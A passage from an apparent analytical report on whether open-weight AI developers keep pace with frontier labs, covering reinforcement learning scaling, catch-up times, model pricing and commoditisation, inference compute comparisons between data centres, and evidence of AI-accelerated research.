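| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

The leading developers moved down this table quickly. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that at that pace, reinforcement learning compute could catch up with total training compute within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to around fourfold a year. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. By November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that point.

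Spending on reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated software in which models practise, also rose. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. The cheap phase therefore ended at the leading companies about when Amodei expected.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

The return on the extra spending is less certain. Ord estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get the improvement that 100 times as much inference compute would bring. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that this estimate relies on a few points from charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Better algorithms can also make performance rise faster with reinforcement learning compute. In one comparison, a newer method's curve was more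 than twice as steep as that of the method DeepSeek used for R1.

The curve can't stay straight forever, since a score cannot exceed 100%. Researchers therefore also fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With a starting score of zero, a ceiling of 100% and B = 0.28, the curve reproduces o1's rise from about a third to two thirds. A leader with ten times the follower's compute is then 16 points ahead near the middle of the curve, but only 9 points ahead once the follower has used 100 times C_mid. The flattening argument could therefore also apply to reinforcement learning.

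Early results cannot show which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both curves fit the observed results almost perfectly, but that their forecasts are highly reliable only up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and vary more in coding and planning. The ceiling also depends on the method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that methods that look better on small compute budgets can be worse on large ones, so a follower that can run only small experiments could choose the wrong one.

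Returns to reinforcement learning also depend on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, and the same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

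As the compute budget for a 20-million-parameter chess model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%, because extra pretraining improved puzzle scores less and less. If the same holds for large language models, flattening and cheap reinforcement learning worked together. Diminishing returns to pretraining helped DeepSeek build a base model close to the leaders' best, and that base model made a few hundred thousand dollars of reinforcement learning so effective.

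### Did the gap reopen?

DeepSeek itself thought so for a while. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) states that the gap between open and closed models "appears to be widening," especially on complex tasks. It attributes this to inefficient attention, too little compute for post-training, and weak performance as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. DeepSeek had a reason to stress these problems because it was introducing a model meant to fix them, but its diagnosis closely matches Amodei's prediction.

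DeepSeek responded by spending more on post-training, which used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining for V3 and more than 10% for V3.2. If V3's pretraining bill is the right baseline, V3.2's post-training cost only somewhat over half a million dollars. That was enough for a special version trained only on reasoning to match Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the month before. The gap seems to have reopened for agent tasks but not for mathematics.

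The gap showed little sign of widening in 2026. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found open models about 4.4 months behind, with their horizons doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. This measure has no ceiling and depends on agent skills that the leaders were spending heavily to improve, so they should have kept or extended their advantage on it.

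The gap didn't vanish either. The title of Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) came from a trend line on the main Artificial Analysis index, which projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the projection because the average lag across 18 tests had been flat at just under five months. On that date, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on another Artificial Analysis index, the one Raschka used.

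Amodei's prediction was therefore wrong as stated. Nearly two years later, more companies can produce good reasoning models. He expected everyone to move up the curve but did not expect followers to keep pace. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi plots coding scores against the cumulative cost of reinforcement learning and finds that scores rise with spending. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it beat the top closed models on two agent tests, but acknowledges a measurable gap in cybersecurity.

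Distillation also reduces the compute followers need, so expensive reinforcement learning protects a leader only if followers cannot train on its model's outputs. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra first learned from solutions generated by R1. It then scored about as well as R1 and o1 after reinforcement learning that used less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from OpenAI's o3-mini, and its reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% of its base model's pretraining compute.

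### Catch-up times in three eras

In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for a pattern over a longer period. They divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. The four main tests for early scaling covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. For reasoning they used harder tests, such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The four main tests for agents covered software engineering, web research, customer service in banking and work in a computer terminal.

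Each era's composite score averages the test results after the best model's result is set to 100. At the start of the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the first serious open rival, Llama 2 70B, scored 39.9. In the reasoning era, R1 began only 12.1 points behind o1. These gaps come from different tests and scales, so they are only roughly comparable.

The researchers then measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. The first catch-up time below counts from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023. The last column is not in the study. It divides each catch-up time by the average interval between the leaders' releases, which was 213, 120 and 51 days in the three eras.

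| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time | Catch-up time in leaders' releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 2.4 |
| o1 | R1-0528, an update of R1 | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 3.6 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. That trend rests on three points, and they acknowledge that they chose the models subjectively and the tests partly by taste. By their own scores, DeepSeek V3 was roughly level with GPT-4o in December 2024 (94.1 against 95.5), about seven months after GPT-4o's release. If they had chosen GPT-4o to represent the first era, catch-up would have become slower in the second.

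Even if the lag did halve, followers may not have become better at catching up. Leaders were also releasing models much faster, and measured in leader releases, followers took about as long to catch up as before, or slightly longer. Each release may bring a smaller improvement than it used to. But when the frontier moves faster, the lag in time shrinks even if followers are no closer in effective compute.

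The study is more useful for the pattern it shows within each era. A leader finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Flattening alone would not produce these repeated jumps. Amodei's argument explains them better, but it also implies that followers should struggle as the new method becomes expensive. Followers still matched the first reasoning and agent models while the leaders' spending on reinforcement learning was rising fast.

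### How much did compute matter before reasoning models?

R1 was built on V3, so the catch-up also depended on a cheap base model that was nearly as good as the leaders'. Mertens and colleagues studied this earlier stage. They took most of their 809 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, added closed models from other sources, and left out reasoning models. They then fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro:

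ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here p is the score after correcting for guessing and C is training compute. The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect measures a company's own advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

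Dividing a developer's effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 makes its compute 2.3 times as effective as that of small developers. Nvidia has the largest effect, 1.41, which makes its compute about 61 times as effective.

A 61-fold advantage could easily outweigh a tenfold shortage of chips, but followers can't rely on having one. The largest differences are among smaller models, and the developer effect includes any help from teacher models. Nvidia and Microsoft, which have the two highest factors, distilled the later reasoning models described above, so some of their measured efficiency may come from other companies' compute. The data are also consistent with DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI being no more efficient than small developers.

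Compute contributed most to the gains at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3, while the model-specific remainder subtracted 1.3, so GPT-4.5 did considerably worse than its estimated compute would predict.

But that estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, looks too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run on public record. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute's contribution drops to 2.2 and more than half of the apparent shortfall disappears. Mertens and colleagues still found that compute was the main driver when they excluded every closed model whose compute was estimated this way.

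Their appendix also contains evidence of flattening that the main text does not discuss. Among major developers' models, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.0 for the 61 with the least compute, but by only 1.6 for the 61 with the most. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models would make the second figure too low, so the real difference may be smaller.

Even the lower figure cannot fully explain V3's performance. Epoch AI's guess for o1, which assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, implies that V3 used about a tenth of GPT-4o's compute. If GPT-4o scored 75% on some test, a model with a tenth of the compute and equal efficiency should score about 65%. But V3 was nearly level with GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite. DeepSeek must have made up the difference through its own designs, the field's progress since GPT-4o, or text written by other companies'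 models.

### Weighing the causes

R1's improvement over V3 is the strongest evidence for the cheap-method explanation. A few hundred thousand dollars of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of V3's base model about fivefold, and no plausible change in pretraining returns could have done that. Flattening helps explain why V3 was close enough to the leaders for this to work, but efficiency probably mattered at least as much.

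Followers' own resources are the most likely explanation for the period from 2025 to 2026. Under the other two explanations, the quality gap should have shrunk steadily or reopened for a long time, and mostly it did neither. One would expect a steady lag if leaders and followers increased their effective compute, including gains from distillation and copied methods, at similar rates. This is partly an argument by elimination, because nobody has published figures comparing followers' reinforcement learning compute with the leaders' over time.

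The most informative test in 2027 would be a large change in relative compute, for instance if leaders open new data centres and followers cannot. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year at the frontier. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, doubling the leaders' advantage should add almost 4 points to the gap, or less if algorithms are improving faster than that figure assumes. Mozilla put the gap at five points on 1 September 2026, though it changes with every release. If the gap stayed the same or shrank on private tests, that would favour flattening, provided followers had not made up the difference by distillation. If it grew on all kinds of tests, that would point to followers' resources. If it grew mainly on the long agent tasks where leaders have expanded reinforcement learning most, that would support the mechanism Amodei proposed but not his date for it.

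## Does convergence turn AI models into a commodity?

A commodity is a product, such as wheat, that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. Sellers can then compete only on price, so the price falls towards the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI model, this is the cost of running it. By the time a model goes on sale, its developer has already paid for research and training. If the developer charges extra to recover that money, customers buy the same thing elsewhere.

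Developers that stay a few months behind the leaders could therefore ruin them financially without overtaking them. That risk depends on how much a leader can earn from a new model before a rival releases an equivalent one.

### How long a developer has to recover its costs

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research and training. Its model costs $1 per million tokens to serve and sells for $1.50, and customers use a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a month. The developer takes in $1.5 billion a month, spends $1 billion on serving, and has $0.5 billion left towards its research bill. After m months, an equally good open-weight model comes out. Any company with enough chips can host it, so the price drops to $1 and the developer earns nothing more towards the bill. Its total profit is:

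profit = m × $0.5 billion − $5 billion

| Months until an equal open-weight model | Profit |
|---|---|
| 4 | −$3.0 billion |
| 7 | −$1.5 billion |
| 10 | 0 |
| 14 | +$2.0 billion |

The best estimate of the lag for open-weight models in early 2026 is six to eight months. With that lag, the developer loses $1 billion to $2 billion. But it would break even after five months if customers used twice as many tokens or paid $2 per million tokens.

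The token price and volume are invented, but the dollar totals follow estimates for GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). While GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, from August to December 2025, the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on serving, for a gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) of around 30%. The roughly $2 billion left did not cover the $5 billion or so that OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four, so open-weight followers were not the main reason for the shortfall. The comparison also understates GPT-5's return, because some of the research will benefit later models.

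Amodei has argued that each model, treated as a separate business, earns more than it cost, and that companies lose money only because they are already paying for a larger successor. Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that this profit depends on a lasting lead. A model that cost $10 billion may never earn the expected twice that amount if an open model matches it after six months.

### Falling prices and falling costs

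Epoch AI compared prices on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. *The Price of Progress* gives a lower estimate, a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It covers a later period and counts the full cost of running a benchmark, including the long answers that reasoning models write.

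Falling prices alone do not show that models have become commodities, because costs have fallen too. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of lower costs from that of shrinking profit margins by looking at open-weight models, which should sell for little more than the cost of the hardware because anyone can host them. Prices for these models fell almost as fast as prices for closed models. After allowing for cheaper chips, the remaining decline was about threefold a year, which the researchers credit to better algorithms. Shrinking margins explained much less of the fall.

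Prices fell fastest for the most capable models, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Leading developers can therefore charge a high price for a new ability only briefly, and they have to keep replacing their models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked prices by market tier instead of by ability. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but flagship prices showed no clear trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Companies could keep charging high prices if they kept improving their flagship models.

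### Who uses open-weight models, and what they pay

Much of the evidence on which models customers choose comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models. According to ITPro, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in 2025 that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models routinely reached at least 90% of closed models' performance and, according to MIT Sloan, cost 87% less.

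According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. These shares imply that customers paid roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models.

List prices for the strongest models are much closer together. In July 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. So most of the difference in what customers pay probably comes from their choice of small, cheap open models. Two versions of V4.1 Flash alone handled 38% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese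 LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

Six of the nine most-used models that week were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. The three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. Yicai Global points out that the data cover only part of the market, leaving out developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. The first three account for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, and the last for a good deal of open-weight use. AI agents also weigh heavily in token counts. They sent 79% of the tokens in November, and they repeatedly reread their earlier work, which is often billed at a large discount.

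Du found that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index squares each company's percentage share and adds the results, so the drop is like going from about two equal competitors to about five. The market is still highly concentrated under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800. Sevilla and colleagues note that a few large sellers can often earn high profits because customers have little choice.

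Open-weight models give customers an alternative, which can hold prices down even if few switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the reference price for Chinese AI services since early 2025, including for customers who never used it. Market shares therefore understate the pressure open models put on prices.

### What the leaders earned in 2026

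Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the $4.7 billion of the previous three months (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). In the third quarter it reached $16.95 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). These figures include the full value of sales through cloud companies' marketplaces (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*), so they look larger than those of a company that subtracts the marketplace's share.

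Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after its first operating profit in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's margin was 15%, down from 19%. This margin already subtracts both research and serving costs, so current sales paid for most of Anthropic's work on future models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no developer can recover its research costs.

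Anthropic's filing shows some pressure on prices. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, lowering revenue growth by about five percentage points. But the company blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) credits new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. The company still had an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A later article, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion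 at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The newspaper's sources mainly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2.

Anthropic's growth had also slowed when its models seemed weaker. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slow third quarter to a "rough patch" in model quality relative to competitors, though it also mentions seasonal effects. Both cases suggest that customers will move their spending to get the best model.

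Finished products may not protect a company for long. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that Anthropic's real advantage is its coding agent, Claude Code, which has 54% of the market among large companies. Customers have connected it to their systems for testing software, releasing it and complying with regulations, so replacing it takes more work than choosing another model, which probably slows switching. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from the tokens customers use and a smaller part from subscriptions, so customers can cut their spending without cancelling anything.

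### Does the best model keep its premium?

Tunguz describes a cycle in which closed developers pull ahead and open ones quickly copy them. On this view, models one step behind the frontier become commodities, but customers keep paying extra for the best. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter traffic, supports this for 2025. It found that large price differences had little effect on usage, and that customers tended to use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheap, high-volume work.

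Others expect the premium to disappear because most customers will not need the best model. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares AI with air travel. After the Boeing 747, engineers could build supersonic airliners, but halving the flight time was not worth the cost. Raffel suspects a good-enough model is much smaller than today's frontier models, and suggests that developers work on shrinking models instead of scaling them up.

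Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, takes a similar view and notes that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025. But this fall is weak evidence of price competition, because the cost of serving free users also reduces the margin. According to press reports cited by Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference that year, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. With revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies a gross margin of about 66% on paying customers.

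Even if the investor's forecast is right, 95% of requests need not account for 95% of spending. On OpenRouter, closed models accounted for 22% of tokens but nearly three quarters of spending. The price premium disappears only if customers run out of harder tasks worth paying for, or if followers can do those tasks almost as soon as the leaders.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that leading developers can still charge a premium, but have to earn it again with each release. Closed models' share of OpenRouter spending has fallen from about 96% to under 75%, although the two figures come from different studies. Total paid spending there rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November, so spending on closed models still rose at least sixfold. Since early October, though, spending has not kept up with the growth in tokens. If better models stop opening up new uses, the leaders will have less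 market growth to offset their falling share.

### Why companies give models away

Some companies publish model weights because they make their money elsewhere. Nvidia is expanding its open Nemotron models, hoping to increase demand for its chips. Economists call models and chips *complements* because when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Cloud companies that rent out chips have a similar incentive.

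Followers also have less to lose than leaders from publishing their models. A model several months behind could not command a high price even if it stayed closed, and publishing it may attract customers who want to modify it or keep their data on their own machines. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, designed its first open-weight model for customization.

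An open developer may earn little even from a very popular model, because other companies can sell the model without having paid for the research. OpenRouter's list of companies that run models for customers grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and several of them often compete to serve the same model. The most-used version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion tokens in one week of November. At $0.12 per million tokens, the average price for AI agents' use of all models on OpenRouter, this would be worth about $8 million, some of which may have gone to other hosts. By comparison, Anthropic's total revenue averaged $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter.

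Companies that depend on selling access to their models could therefore respond to low margins by ending open releases, especially once their models are good enough to sell at a premium. Meta released the leading open-weight model of mid-2024 but kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed. Nvidia would still have a reason to publish models, since cheap models help it sell chips.

### Could low margins slow frontier spending?

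A company with a gross margin of 50% could use half its compute to serve customers and the other half for research, and its gross profit would cover the research half. A LessWrong post, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, points out that this works only when compute stops growing quickly. Suppose a company will need three times as much compute next year, half of it for customers. If it wants to use as much compute for research now as it will use for customers next year, the research alone would take 1.5 times all the compute it currently has.

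Companies cover the shortfall with investors' money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Falling margins could slow frontier spending well before they reach zero, if investors conclude that they won't get their money back. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, while OpenAI reportedly struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. Investors may also push prices up. According to *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, 2026), shareholders in newly public AI companies are likely to demand wider margins, though open-weight models limit how far those companies can raise prices.

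Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Williams estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to pay for its compute. Long contracts like these would keep spending high for a while even if margins collapsed, but some are easier to leave than others. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX can be ended with 90 days' notice.

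## Does more compute for running models keep the leaders ahead?

A developer with more chips can get much more work out of its model than a rival with an equally good one, because it can run its model more. A leader could therefore keep an advantage in inference compute after losing its lead in model quality. It could let the model think longer about each task, run more copies on more tasks, or use copies for AI research. All of these uses have diminishing returns, but for different reasons.

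### Thinking longer about one task

Toby Ord roughly estimates that 100 times as much inference compute helps as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which implies that o1 gained about 30 percentage points on AIME for each tenfold increase in thinking. That rate can hold only in the middle of the scale because scores can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues therefore list inference scaling among the converging measures, on which the gap eventually closes.

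Later price data suggest that a bigger thinking budget gives only a short lead in some fields. In the mathematics results from *The Price of Progress*, ten times the budget gave a lead equal to only about three months of progress, though the advantage lasted longer on the science test GPQA Diamond.

A developer can also let the model attempt a problem many times and keep any answer that passes a check. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table compares a leader that can run 100 attempts with a rival that can run seven.

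| Success rate per attempt | Leader, 100 attempts | Rival, 7 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | almost 100% | 92% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 52% |
| 1% | 63% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.7% |

The larger budget adds little on problems the model often solves. On problems it hardly ever solves, the leader's chance of success is nearly 14 times the rival's, about the same as the ratio of their budgets. Extra attempts should therefore help most when success is rare but easy to check, as in finding a proof or a security flaw. Real attempts are not independent, though, and more attempts would probably have made little difference on the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

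A rival with few chips can also use as much compute as the leader on the few problems it cares about most, though its total capacity limits how many problems it can work on this intensively. The leader can't simply buy more speed either, because a model has to write each token before it can start on the next. An agent working at 100 tokens a second produces 8.6 million tokens a day, however many other chips the leader has.

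### Thirty million copies or two million

The size of the fleet matters more when there is a lot of separate work to do. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 50 billion active parameters, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, therefore needs roughly 10¹¹ operations per token. On a cluster that delivers 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second:

3 × 10²⁰ / 10¹¹ = 3 billion tokens a second

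3 billion / 100 = 30 million agents, each writing 100 tokens a second

A rival with 7% of the compute and an equal model could run about 2 million.

The 7% comes from comparing two real data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It is probably one of the largest in China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's peak at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which implies about 2.2 × 10²¹ for Colossus 2.

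Colossus 2 would deliver the example's 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations if it ran at 13% of its peak. That is a plausible rate for inference, which uses chips less fully than training does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their cost estimates for reinforcement learning, which mostly consists of running the model, although their appendix gives 1% to 10%. At 1%, Colossus 2 would run about 2 million agents and Horinger 160,000.

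### How memory lowers both numbers

Chips do so little useful arithmetic during inference mainly because they spend much of their time waiting for memory. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. One read can serve many agents at once, but the chip must also read each agent's stored keys and values separately, and these grow with the length of the text.

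With DeepSeek V3's compressed attention, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of it for each new token, so an agent writing 100 tokens a second needs 900 gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for fewer than four agents. Colossus 2, with the power of about 1.1 million H100s, could therefore run about 4 million agents instead of 30 million, using only 2% of its peak arithmetic. Storage is a looser limit, because at 80 gigabytes per H100 the site could hold the texts of about 10 million such agents if the model took up no room.

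Shorter texts and better attention designs, such as DeepSeek V4's, relax these limits. But the simple calculation also leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which grows with text length too, so the figures of 30 million and 2 million are best read as upper bounds.

Memory constrains both sites, so it changes their totals more than the ratio between them. Huawei's chips may lose less, because they have more memory relative to their computing power. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory in 2026. Huawei's main difficulty is obtaining memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, and Epoch expects that gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028.

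### How firm is the 7%?

Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated the site's compute indirectly. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power each building could use, and assumed each was full of the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 and enough to run about 1 to 4 million agents in the example. Epoch expects another building to raise the central estimate to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026.

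Comparing the largest sites is also less informative for inference than for training. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, while separate copies of a model can run in any building with power and a network connection. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they equal about 690,000 H100s, or 60% of Colossus 2. However, no single Chinese developer can use them all, and American companies have many other sites.

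### Moonshot's shortage and other companies' chips

Moonshot ran out of capacity within days of announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections, according to a company statement quoted in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). The company said it would devote all available computing resources to existing subscribers and sell more subscriptions as new capacity came online.

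Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connects the pause with China's wider difficulty getting AI chips. Sudden success could overwhelm a company anywhere, and OpenAI was also short of chips in 2025, but Moonshot had the strongest open-weight model of the time and had to turn customers away.

Moonshot had a partial remedy in its plan to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others had built. Chan expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, and thought that limited access to chips made open release more attractive to Chinese developers. Only well-equipped hosts can run K3, because its 2.8 trillion parameters alone, at one byte each, fill the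 memory of 35 H100s.

An open-weight developer's small fleet of chips therefore matters much less to customers than the Horinger comparison suggests. The number of copies of K3 in use depends on the chips of everyone who hosts it, including American ones. Moonshot itself gains less, because the other hosts' chips don't run its experiments and so don't make up for its shortage of research compute.

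### AI researchers at Anthropic and Google

Leaders could do most to reopen the gap by using their extra compute to run models that help with AI research. If copies of today's best model speed up work on the next one, the developer with the best model and the most chips should improve faster than its rivals.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence that this has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with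 a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

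In October, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the company itself, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Google has plenty of chips, so chips alone are evidently not enough to speed up research. Both findings can be true, since the companies may use AI differently and METR's estimate relies on a benchmark index that Google does not share. But Google was assessing its own model, whereas METR, despite the redactions, was an outsider.

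The quality of the AI researchers seems to matter as well as their number. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A leader that keeps its best model in-house for a few months could have a similar advantage over rivals. Once it sells the model, rivals who can buy access get the same help. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and much research is harder to score.

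### Experiments and work that cannot be split

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If training compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
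- Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute. If labour and experiments are about equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four- to ninefold.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement up to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

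An equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows what this means for a rival. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to model progress in software:

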